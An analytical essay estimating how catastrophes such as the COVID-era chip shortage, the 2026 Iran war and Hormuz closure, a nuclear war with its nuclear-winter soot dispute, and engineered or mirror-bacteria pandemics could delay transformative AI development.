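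AI laboratories switched to working from home, which software research allowed. The chip shortage, which lasted from late 2020 into 2023, was a greater danger to AI. Carmakers had given up capacity at chip plants, and it went to laptops, phones and other electronics that people stuck at home were buying in large numbers, so none was left when car sales recovered. A winter storm then shut chip plants in Texas in February 2021, and a month later a fire damaged a Japanese plant that made chips for cars. In normal times other factories might have made up the lost output. The US Commerce Department found that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

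The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of the shortage. Most of the missing chips were cheap, older types, and a car worth tens of thousands of dollars could sit unfinished because it lacked a chip that cost a few dollars.

New factories could not end the shortage quickly. A plant takes years to build, and the few suppliers of its machines had long backlogs. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production only in late 2024. Chipmakers also had little reason to build plants for the older chips that carmakers needed, because these earned low profits and the shortage might be over before the plants opened. Much of the relief came in 2022 and 2023 because people bought fewer laptops and phones, which left some chipmakers with more chips than they could sell.

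The computing power used to train the largest AI models shows no sign of a slowdown during the chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, announced in May 2020, and about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is about a 67-fold increase in 2.8 years, or 4.5-fold a year. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, so growth during the shortage matched the longer trend.

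AI progress might have been faster without the COVID-19 pandemic, but any delay was probably short. The advanced chips that AI developers bought were very profitable for everyone in the supply chain, and in 2020 developers needed far fewer of them than phone makers did. The pandemic also raised demand for online services, which enriched the companies funding AI. A chip shortage like the one during the pandemic could do more harm now, because AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips and cannot grow by taking a small extra share from other customers.

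### The Iran war and the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. This blocked about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) appeared on 10 April, early enough to count as a forecast. It predicted that the war would not seriously harm AI unless it escalated dramatically, even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. Its author warned that he was no expert on war, oil or helium.

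Natural gas prices had risen by about 70% in Europe and Asia. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which make most of the world's AI chips and memory, get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. The United States, which has most of the data centres, was largely protected from the rise. It produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid up the domestic price.

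TSMC uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, but its electricity bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of its revenue, and it keeps more than half its revenue as operating profit. Even if a power shortage doubled its electricity costs, it could absorb the increase or pass it on to Nvidia, which makes large profits on the same chips. Epoch AI estimated that electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the chip plants. Rationing was a likelier danger than high prices, but the governments of Taiwan and South Korea would probably cut off other industries first.

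Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and to keep unwanted gases away from them. By one estimate they consume 24% of the world's supply, with the rest going to uses such as hospital scanners and fibre optics. If the world lost a third of its helium and chipmakers kept all of theirs, other users would have to cut their use by more than 40%. Epoch AI expected roughly this to happen, because makers of AI chips can pay more than almost any other buyer.

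Data centres were more exposed than chip plants. Existing ones would keep running, because an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000. But an energy shock that raised total costs by 10–20% could make developers in Europe or Asia cancel planned sites. In the Gulf, Iran had struck Amazon and Oracle data centres and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI thought lost Gulf investment might matter most. Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, compared with total AI spending that might soon exceed $1 trillion a year.

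The crisis dragged on for months, which was a hard test of the forecast. A two-week ceasefire in April did not restore normal shipping. In June, the two sides agreed on a framework to reopen the strait, and oil and gas cargoes began to move again, as Okasaka, Lerh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Shippers remain cautious on Hormuz strait transit*. By late August, the agreement had broken down. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the strait would not reopen unless the United States accepted their conditions, according to Ehab and Choukeir (2026) in *Iran and Oman reach accord on Strait of Hormuz, Revolutionary Guards say*.

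*Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that in mid-November, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65% below its pre-war level and attacks on tankers continued. That count includes ships that the US military says it helped through with their tracking signals off. *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (hormuz.now, 2026) counts only ships that broadcast their position, and it put traffic at about 4% of normal in late October. The Gulf's oil exports recovered much better than shipping did, and by October they were only 26% below their pre-war level.

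Taiwan was vulnerable to a helium shortage when the crisis began. Nearly 88% of its imports of rare gases, which include helium, came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. By July, about five months into the crisis, the United States had become the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

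This did not end the shortage. In October, VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026) described a severe helium shortage that threatened to disrupt AI chip production. Other materials had also become more expensive. In July, Chiang's *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (2026) reported that the oil shortage was raising manufacturers' costs but had not yet directly caused a chip shortage.

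TSMC's accounts show no sign of a stoppage. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $46.72 billion, up 41% from a year earlier, and its profit set a record for the sixth quarter in a row, according to 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026). Its gross margin fell from the previous quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to growing shipments of new 2-nanometre chips.

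Revenue is only a rough guide to output, because a company can also earn more by raising prices or selling more advanced products. TSMC might have made even more chips without the war. But a record quarter would have been very unlikely if a lack of gas or helium had closed its main production lines for weeks. Epoch AI's forecast was right about chip plants at least until the end of September.

The forecast for data centres is harder to judge. Companies kept buying AI chips in record amounts, which suggests that they were still building data centres. Sales figures cannot show whether developers moved projects from the Gulf, Europe or Asia to the United States, or how many smaller projects they cancelled. If most projects moved, the war will have changed where AI runs much more than when transformative AI arrives.

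### Recovery with most of the world intact

In all these cases, most of the world economy survived and could pay for repairs. After 1945, Japan and West Germany could trade with the United States, whose factories had not been bombed. During the COVID-19 shortage, the plants that made carmakers' chips were still running. In 2026, Taiwan could buy American helium because American gas fields were thousands of miles from the war.

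Outbidding other buyers for helium or electricity also has a limit, because it only moves the shortage to them. If the world lost more than about three-quarters of its helium supply, chipmakers would have less than they use now even if they bought all the rest. They would run short after a much smaller loss if governments kept helium for their own hospitals and factories, or if ships could not deliver it.

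The historical record is therefore most useful for the two smaller sizes of setback, from months up to about ten years. Scaling these up would be a poor way to estimate larger ones, because a nuclear war that destroyed chip plants on several continents, or a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, could also ruin the countries that would otherwise have helped. Even smaller disasters can do lasting damage. The German universities did not make up for the scientists they had lost, even with rich countries around them after 1945.

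## A nuclear war between major powers

A nuclear war between major powers could destroy the outside help that made those recoveries possible. The United States and Russia hold about nine-tenths of the world's roughly 12,500 nuclear warheads, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. Suppose Russia and NATO go to war in 2028 and use much of their arsenals, while China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea stay out. Such a war is unlikely in any one year, but it would destroy data centres and chips, along with many of the people, power lines and trading partners that AI developers depend on. Smoke from burning cities might then ruin harvests in countries that took no part.

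### Losing computing power and nothing else

The delay from lost hardware alone is the easiest to estimate. Felix Choussat's *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) models strikes on AI hardware and estimates a delay of one to five years. Choussat built the model to test a theory of deterrence in which rival countries hold back from building superintelligence because each expects the others to sabotage it.

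Choussat measures progress in "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new method that halves the computation needed to train a model doubles effective compute, even with no new chips. To estimate when a country would have enough effective compute for a superhuman AI researcher and for a superintelligence, Choussat combined a forecast of the world's compute, Epoch AI's data on which countries have it, and the AI Futures Project's model of how extra compute speeds up software research. Removing some of the compute on a chosen date gives a slower timeline. The delay is the difference between the two timelines.

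Losing chip plants would cause a longer delay than losing chips, which new production would soon replace, but the difference shrinks as the goal gets closer. Better algorithms can also make up for some of the missing chips. As a simplified example, suppose that compute grows 3.3-fold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a rate chosen for illustration. Effective compute then grows about tenfold a year, so a country that needs ten times as much is one year from its goal, and one that needs a thousand times as much is three years away. The example also assumes that if the chip plants close, they stay closed for four years and then resume where they left off.

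The government can also pool the surviving compute by giving it to the leading AI company. In the table, that company has a fifth of the country's compute before the attack and receives nine-tenths of what survives.

| What happens | Delay if the goal was one year away | Delay if the goal was three years away |
|---|---|---|
| The country loses 90% of its chips | 0.1 years | Under 0.1 years |
| Chip plants close for four years | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
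| Both | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |
| Both, and the government pools surviving compute | 1.8 years | 1.7 years |
| Only the plants close, and the government pools compute | 0.3 years early | 1.4 years |

If the chip plants close when transformative AI is a year away, better algorithms can supply the missing tenfold improvement in about two years, before any plant reopens. If the country has also lost its existing chips, algorithms would have to supply a hundredfold improvement, so it has to wait for the plants to reopen.

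Choussat's full simulation has a similar pattern. Losing both existing chips and chip plants adds little to the greatest possible delay, but the delay stays large for longer as AI gets closer. Pooling nearly cancels that combined loss, partly because the leading company also stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. Unlike the table, the simulation also includes the slowdown in software progress when compute is scarce, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. The delays in the table are therefore probably too short.

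The delay would be much longer if the country kept losing the new compute it added. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so the fewer chips a country has left, the more each further loss slows its research. A failed electricity grid could have much the same effect as repeated attacks, because the country couldn't power new chips.

All these results assume that the country keeps racing and that someone pays whatever the original schedule costs. Choussat acknowledges that investors and insurers would hesitate to put billions of dollars into buildings that an enemy had just shown it could destroy, though a government might step in. If the funding continues, destruction only delays AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues, without a simulation, that sabotage could slow the most advanced projects but probably could not stop progress permanently. These assumptions are reasonable for a country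 that has lost some data centres and is otherwise working normally, but a country that has lost its largest cities would have more urgent uses for its money.

### Power, suppliers, engineers and food

After a war between Russia and NATO, American and European developers would face several problems that the simulation leaves out. Nobody has measured how much each would delay AI, so the figures given here are rough estimates.

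Electricity would probably fail first. Nuclear strikes would damage the grid directly, and a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere also produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging currents through wires and electronics across a huge area. In 1962, an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. Engineers disagree about how many large transformers a pulse would ruin today. Even in peacetime, utilities have recently waited two to four years for the largest ones. After a war, the factories that make them might have no power either. Grid failure alone might delay AI in the warring countries by two to five years.

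Taiwan's chip plants would be untouched in this war, but they would lose many of their suppliers and customers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the mirrors in those machines come from Zeiss in Germany. American companies write most of the chip-design software and design most of the AI chips. TSMC could run for a time on spare parts, but its most advanced production lines would start to fail as machines broke down and nobody could repair them.

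ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to the first chips on sale in 2019. A second developer would be faster, because it would know that the method works, would have finished machines to study and could hire the technicians who maintain them in Asia. Replacing the lost suppliers would plausibly take five to fifteen years. East Asia could make somewhat older chips in the meantime, since Nikon in Japan builds the previous generation of printing machines. Those chips would use more electricity for the same work, but AI developers could still train large models on them.

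The chips that survived the war would also wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody could replace them, half would be gone in less than seven years. Better algorithms could therefore sustain AI progress more easily through a short interruption than a long one.

The loss of skilled people would last longer than the loss of most buildings, as it did in German universities. Many leading AI companies are headquartered in or near San Francisco, so destroying that one urban area could kill a large share of the people who have trained the biggest models. Training replacements might take five to ten years. AI systems could do some of the work in the meantime, but only where enough chips and electricity survived to run them.

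Governments would also have to feed people before they paid for chips. The United States stopped making civilian cars from early 1942 until 1945, even though its car factories were undamaged, because it needed the workers and steel for the war. After a nuclear war, fuel, fertiliser and electricity would go first to farms, water pumps and hospitals. This might delay AI by two to five years if harvests were close to normal, but it could delay AI by a decade or more if they failed.

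The total delay would be shorter than the sum of these delays, because survivors could train engineers while they repaired the grid. But food and power have to come before chip plants, and chips before new data centres. Restoring food and power might take five years, replacing suppliers and plants another five to fifteen, and building large data centres about four more, for a total of 14 to 24 years. Allowing for mistakes and political turmoil, ten to thirty years is a reasonable estimate for the United States and Europe. The delay for the world could be much shorter if another country carried on developing AI.

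### The dispute over soot

Whether another country could carry on depends largely on the weather after the war. Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, above the clouds that would otherwise wash it out, it could spread around the world and block sunlight for years. The resulting cold and darkness is called a nuclear winter.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They assumed that a war between India and Pakistan would put 5 to 47 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, depending on the number and size of the weapons, and that one between the United States and Russia would put up 150 million tonnes. They used climate models to estimate the cooling, and crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have once its stores ran out.

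In the smallest simulated war between India and Pakistan, the world's crops and fisheries produce about 7% fewer calories in the first five years, and about 255 million people starve by the end of the second year. In the largest, production falls by up to half and about 2.5 billion people starve. In the simulated war between the United States and Russia, crop production falls by around 90% within three to four years, and more than 5 billion people starve. These figures assume that countries stop trading food.

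Xia and colleagues took their soot amounts from earlier work, and these are the most disputed part of the estimate. Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his collaborators have long argued that burning cities would send millions of tonnes of soot high into the atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged this in 2018. In their simulation of a regional war with 100 small weapons, fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million tonnes rose above 12 kilometres. Robock's group had modelled a similar war with 5 million tonnes in the upper atmosphere, about 25 times as much.

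Robock and two colleagues replied that Reisner's team had simulated an area with too little fuel and had stopped the calculation after 40 minutes. Reisner's team then simulated a denser area and stood by its conclusion. In 2020, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Fires in lightly built areas left most of the soot low enough for rain to remove it, while fires in areas with much more fuel could lift soot high enough to cool the planet for years.

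In 2017, sunlight warmed smoke from Canadian wildfires, lifting it from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. This supports Robock's claim that soot can keep rising after a fire has gone out, but it does not show how much soot a burning city would produce. Robock and a colleague looked for global cooling caused by smoke from the Japanese cities that burned in 1945, but could not distinguish any from normal temperature variation and errors in the records.

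Reisner's team did not model a war between the United States and Russia. If the same factor of 25 applied to such a war, the 150 million tonnes of soot would shrink to about 6 million, close to the smallest India–Pakistan case. Hundreds of millions of people might still starve, on top of those killed by the bombs, but most countries could produce nearly as much food as before. The factor could easily be different, because the bombs would be larger and the cities are built differently.

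The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review ordered by the US Congress in 2021, follows four plausible wars from the explosions to the effects on society, leaving out radioactive fallout. The committee concluded that the most uncertain stages were the fires and their smoke, and the response of people and economies. Errors at each stage also carry over into the next. For example, if estimates of the amount of soot and of the effect of a given amount of soot on food supplies could each be off by a factor of three, the estimated effect on food supplies could be off by a factor of nine in either direction.

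The National Academies recommended that American agencies fund several groups to model the same war scenarios and compare the results. The committee also wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This advice is a good reason not to treat 150 million tonnes as the expected result of an American–Russian war, but it does not support the lowest estimates either. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, still describes scientists as divided.

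### How soot changes the timeline

If the low estimates are right, the war's effect on AI would depend mainly on which countries it hits. Harvests outside the war zone would fall only a little, so an undamaged country could keep its factories and universities open. It would still suffer a severe depression, because much of world trade would end.

Even then, food shortages could become a problem for chip plants. Japan grows less than 40% of the calories it eats, and Taiwan only about a third. If other countries stopped exporting grain after a small fall in harvests, both governments would have to choose between feeding their people and supplying their industries. TSMC can outbid almost anyone for electricity or helium, but its money would help less if exporters refused to sell food at any price.

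If the high estimates are right, staying out of the war would give China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan little protection. All four lie in the part of the world where cold would damage crops most. With crop production down by around 90% and no food trade, most of their people could starve within about two years. Their chip plants would still be standing, but most of the people who knew how to run them might be dead. The setback could last several decades to more than a century, depending on whether industry survived anywhere and how fast survivors rebuilt.

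Much of the range between these cases is also dangerous. By the same calculations, about 2.5 billion people could starve if a large war produced 47 million tonnes of soot, less than a third of the high estimate. Governments would probably need nearly all their fuel and labour to keep most of their people alive, so AI development might stop for a decade even if every chip plant survived.

These estimates leave out much of what people would do in response. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the longer-term effects depend heavily on how food systems adapt, including whether people can scale up emergency foods. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which works out diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, treats the damage to industry, energy and trade as a major uncertainty. Successful adaptation could save billions of lives,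 and it would also shorten the setback to AI by keeping engineers alive and governments in control.

### Who could resume AI development

China is the country most likely to continue developing AI after a war between Russia and NATO, if soot levels stay low. It has experienced AI researchers, a large electricity grid and a government that already supports the technology. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in 2026. Losing every American laboratory would therefore destroy much less knowledge than it would have a few years earlier.

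China would have far fewer chips. In May 2025 it had 15% of the world's AI cluster performance, and Choussat assumes that its share of compute will fall to 9% as export controls tighten. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a 15% share equals the whole world's compute about 19 months earlier, and a 9% share equals its compute two years earlier. This agrees with the rule of thumb in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold lead in compute with one to two years of progress.

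If AI can soon speed up its own research with the chips already installed, as Kokotajlo expects, China might build superhuman AI only a year or two later than the United States would have. Spreading it through the economy would take longer because that needs many more chips. If progress requires years of new hardware, as Erdil expects, China's position would be much weaker. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, providing less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Chinese companies also train models on American compute, which they would lose in the war.

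Taiwan's plants could make up for some of this. With its American customers gone, TSMC would have strong reasons to sell to China, and the Taiwanese government would have lost its main protector. China might also try to take the island by force, but that could destroy the plants or drive away their staff, and even intact plants would need to replace their European suppliers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers another route, in which a settlement after a war over Taiwan gives China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. An American government that did not yet take advanced AI seriously might agree to this without asking for much in return.

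But the war might not spare China. An American government facing its own destruction could attack China to stop it from dominating the world afterwards. If bombs also fell on East Asia, the world would lose most of its advanced chip plants as well as the companies that build their machines. Countries such as India and Brazil have engineers and heavy industry, but they would have to develop advanced chip-making almost from scratch, with few experienced people to teach them.

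A war between the United States and China could leave Europe with ASML and its suppliers, and with an Intel plant in Ireland that makes fairly advanced chips. But Europe has little of the world's AI compute and depends on Asia for memory. Its AI industry could plausibly take ten to twenty years to recover, if Russia stayed out of the war and harvests held up. A war between India and Pakistan would destroy very little AI hardware. Whether it delayed AI by more than a year or two would depend mainly on how much the soot from burning cities cooled the climate.

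The table gives rough estimates of the setback to transformative AI, including the time needed to make enough chips for the whole economy.

| War and soot | Who could resume | Estimated setback |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO, little soot, with AI already speeding up its own research | China, using chips it already has | 2–7 years |
| Russia and NATO, little soot, with AI still needing many more chips | China, with plants in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | 5–15 years |
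| Russia, NATO and East Asia, little soot | Survivors in the warring countries, or other industrial countries | 15–40 years |
| Any large war with 150 million tonnes of soot | Probably nobody for decades | Several decades to more than a century |

The delay in the first row is close to the result of the hardware simulation, even though the war would be far more destructive than anything Choussat modelled. The delay is short only because one large AI developer escapes the war.

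### The survivor's values

The country that resumes AI development would also greatly influence what the AI is for. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, made this point in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether nuclear war could cause human extinction. Shulman thinks that direct extinction from nuclear war is very unlikely, and less likely than some well-known estimates suggest. But he argued that most of the danger nuclear war poses to the long-term future comes from outcomes other than extinction.

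Shulman's example was a war with Russia that largely destroyed the economies of NATO countries and their chip supply chains. China would then dominate the world just as powerful AI was arriving. He thought this would greatly raise the chance of permanent totalitarianism, in which one dictator's values override those of everyone else. Today dictators eventually die, and they need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may rebel. Advanced AI might remove the need for that cooperation and keep enforcing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

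Shulman's opponent in the debate replied that researchers had done little work on how much it matters whether a democracy or an autocracy develops powerful AI first, or on how likely any regime is to become permanent. He also thought that most of the risk of permanent totalitarianism came from scenarios without a major catastrophe. He would not have been surprised if the chance of a nuclear war this century leading to such a regime through AI was below one in 100 million.

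That figure is hard to defend. Even at the superforecasters' low rate of 0.05% a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is between 3% and 4%. For the overall risk to be below one in 100 million, the chance that such a catastrophe leads to a permanent regime would have to be below one in three million. Nobody knows enough about politics after a nuclear war to be so confident. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much larger the risk is, and Shulman did not give a number.

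Shulman's concern is strongest if the war produces too little soot to cause a severe nuclear winter. A war followed by a normal harvest would kill far fewer people than one that caused a famine, but it could leave one government with the only large AI industry in the world. If billions starved, there might be no such government, and the society that eventually resumed AI development could have values that nobody can predict today.

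The argument also applies to survivors other than China. A democracy that survived a nuclear war might keep its emergency powers, censor its press and put AI under military control. If powerful AI arrived while those measures were in force, they could be much harder to reverse than earlier wartime controls. A war might therefore change the values that shape AI even if the same country stayed in the lead.

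Shulman also argued that an all-out war would greatly increase the chance that a government released a hidden arsenal of biological weapons, including diseases designed to cause a pandemic. His opponent asked for evidence, which is hard to find for secret programmes. If that happened, the war would already have damaged many of the hospitals, laboratories and vaccine plants that could have contained the disease.

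## An engineered pandemic

An engineered pandemic starts with a germ that people have altered or made. An attack or a laboratory accident could spread it, even without a war. The pandemic would kill many people and keep others at home, but unlike a nuclear war, it would leave chip plants, data centres, power lines and libraries standing.

A pandemic would leave chips intact, so it should delay AI less than a war with the same death toll. In the earlier nuclear war example, a country one year from its goal was delayed about two years less if it kept its chips. But the chips are useful only if somebody can keep the power on.

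A pandemic is worse than a nuclear war in one respect, because it could reach every country with an AI industry within weeks, while a war between Russia and NATO might leave East Asia unharmed. Some islands might keep the disease out. Taiwan, for example, closed its borders in 2020 and had fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths before 2022. But Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC would still depend on foreign suppliers whose staff were sick or afraid to come to work.

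### How absent workers stop a chip plant

Some essential services cannot run when many of their staff are absent. According to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015), about 90% of the staff at a water treatment plant are critical to keeping it running, and a refinery that loses 30% of its staff has to shut down.

Illness alone would rarely cause losses that large. If half of a refinery's workers fall ill during a twelve-week wave and each misses two weeks, about 8% are absent on average. Fear could keep many more away. Balicer and colleagues found in 2006 that nearly half of the public health workers they surveyed in Maryland would probably not report for duty in an influenza pandemic, and people would have more reason to stay home if the disease were deadlier.

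Lockdowns slow the spread among people who can stay at home, but *Essential Workers at Risk* (2025) points out that they do little to protect those who must keep going to work. Splitting staff into rotating teams may reduce infections, but it leaves fewer people to do the same work.

Good masks and respirators would help more if there were enough of them. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) simulated supply and demand many times and found that the protective equipment countries could get quickly would fall far short of what vital workers needed. China and the United States make most of the world's respirators, and both would probably keep their own.

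Once one service fails, others may follow. Water plants need electricity and chemical deliveries. Lorry drivers need fuel from refineries, and power stations need fuel, spare parts and repair crews. Chip plants depend on all of these and cope badly with interruptions. Samsung's plant in Austin took more than a month to recover from the Texas blackout of February 2021, even though its staff and suppliers were available.

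Companies can prepare for some of this. WaterISAC's *Power Companies Implementing Shelter-in-Place during Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020) describes how, in April 2020, electric utilities in Florida and New York had volunteers live at their workplaces between shifts. That is practical for a control room, but it would be much harder for TSMC, which has more than 80,000 employees, and harder still for all of its suppliers. Governments would also have to decide whom to protect first. CISA's *Guidance on Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers*, the official American list, covers information technology, defence, farming, transport and many other fields, so being on it would not guarantee anyone a respirator.

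Deaths, unlike absences, can cause small teams to lose a skill for good. Suppose chip-making depends on 1,000 specialised skills, each held by only three people. If 1% of people die at random, the chance of losing even one skill is about one in a thousand. If 10% die, the industry loses one skill on average, and if half die, it loses 125. Real losses would be more clustered, since colleagues infect each other. The numbers are invented, but they show why five times as many deaths could do far more than five times as much damage.

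Meanwhile, the empty buildings would deteriorate. Staff with enough time could drain a chip plant's pipes and seal its machines before leaving. If they left without doing so, air filtration would stop, damp and dust would get into the clean rooms, and corrosive chemicals would sit in the pumps. Switched-off AI chips in a dry building should last much longer, but the batteries and cooling systems around them would need repairs.

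### Three death tolls

Nobody has measured how long a severe pandemic would delay AI. The estimates in the table are conjecture, and they assume that AI still needs several more years of new chips.

| Share of people who die | Deaths worldwide | Delay if power, water and food supplies hold | Delay if they fail in most countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 80 million | Months to two years | Unlikely to happen |
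| About 10% | 800 million | 3–8 years | Several decades |
| Over 50% | More than 4 billion | 15–50 years | A century or more |

The 1918 influenza is a precedent for the first row. Barro and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it killed about 2% of the world's population and reduced economic output by around 6% in a typical country. A similar pandemic today could disrupt production more, because people would probably stay at home more and chip-making relies on more distant suppliers. But if the whole chip industry worked at half its normal pace for a year, it would fall only six months behind. Nervous investors could add another year to the delay.

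If a pandemic killed 10% of people, the loss of engineers would cause some delay, but probably not most of it. German university departments that lost a tenth of their scientists in the 1930s became less productive but kept working. More of the delay would come from the months or years when nobody could work or travel safely. If chip plants ran at a quarter of their normal pace for two years, they would lose a year and a half of production. Restarting suppliers might take another year or two, and governments with ruined finances would have other things to pay for.

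This middle case is also the hardest to predict, because the outcome depends on whether essential services keep running. People quickly leave a city that has no running water, and they spread the disease and need food that nobody is delivering. Hunger could then kill more people than the disease did, which would make the outcome of a 10% pandemic similar to the one in the third row.

Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether humanity could recover from a collapse, uses a pandemic that kills half the population as one of her main cases. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), she describes a pandemic that destroys no physical infrastructure and has no lasting effect on the climate. Survivors would each have about twice as much farmland, housing and machinery as people had before, and twice as many AI chips.

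The Black Death is a partial precedent. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans in the mid-fourteenth century, and kings, courts and universities kept functioning. But most Europeans then grew their own food and had no power grid to maintain. Chipmakers also need a huge market to pay for each new leading-edge plant, and half of their customers would be gone. The world might keep making older chips for decades before it could make the best ones again.

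All of these delays shrink if AI can already speed up its own research using existing chips, as Kokotajlo expects. A company could then house a few hundred engineers and technicians at a data centre, as the utilities did in 2020, and continue its research even if the pandemic closed most of the chip industry. It would still need a working grid, and it would have to persuade its staff to leave their families.

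### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The earlier yearly estimates for pandemics mostly left out laboratory accidents and attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) examines these risks and how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might add to them. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

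The median expert answered 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% on the assumption that, by early 2026, AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory work. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

Taken literally, this means the median expert's forecast for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But the experts treated the test as a sign that AI could help an attacker in practice, and they might have trusted it less if they had known how soon AI would pass it.

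The experts also thought that safeguards would work. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their best models closed and resistant to misuse, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Several developers let anyone download their models, so the first condition does not hold today.

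*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks without human guidance. A random half could use the best AI models of the time, without some of their usual safety filters, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

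This surprised the forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 superforecasters and experts had predicted median success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. After 65 of them learned the results, their median forecast of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median forecast was 0.7% if a future trial were to find that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others did.

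The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 AI, but models have improved a lot since then. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Both surveys counted outbreaks far smaller than those in the table, whose mildest case has about 800 times as many deaths as an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold rise in the death toll halves the chance of an outbreak. An epidemic that killed 10% of humanity would then be about a fifteenth as likely as one that killed 100,000 people. Its risk would be 0.02% a year if the risk of the smaller outbreak is 0.3%, and 0.1% if it is 1.5%. If each tenfold rise cut the chance to a fifth instead, both results would be about 36 times smaller.

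Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more pessimistic. They gave a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic would delay AI past 2043, or about 0.26% a year. Getting that figure from the surveys requires assuming that most large human-caused outbreaks turn into global disasters, or that AI will raise the risk well above 1.5%. Either could be true, because someone who designs a disease to kill as many people as possible may not produce the usual mix of small and large outbreaks.

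### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a more distant biological danger, but could be much worse. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, and nobody has made one yet. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that many immune defences might fail against it and that many natural predators of bacteria might be unable to eat it. They could not rule out that it would spread across many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

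Some of the 38 scientists had once hoped to create mirror bacteria. All 38 called for funders to stop supporting that goal, and thought no countermeasure was likely to be enough once the bacteria had spread. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still trying to create mirror bacteria, and that after a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating them.

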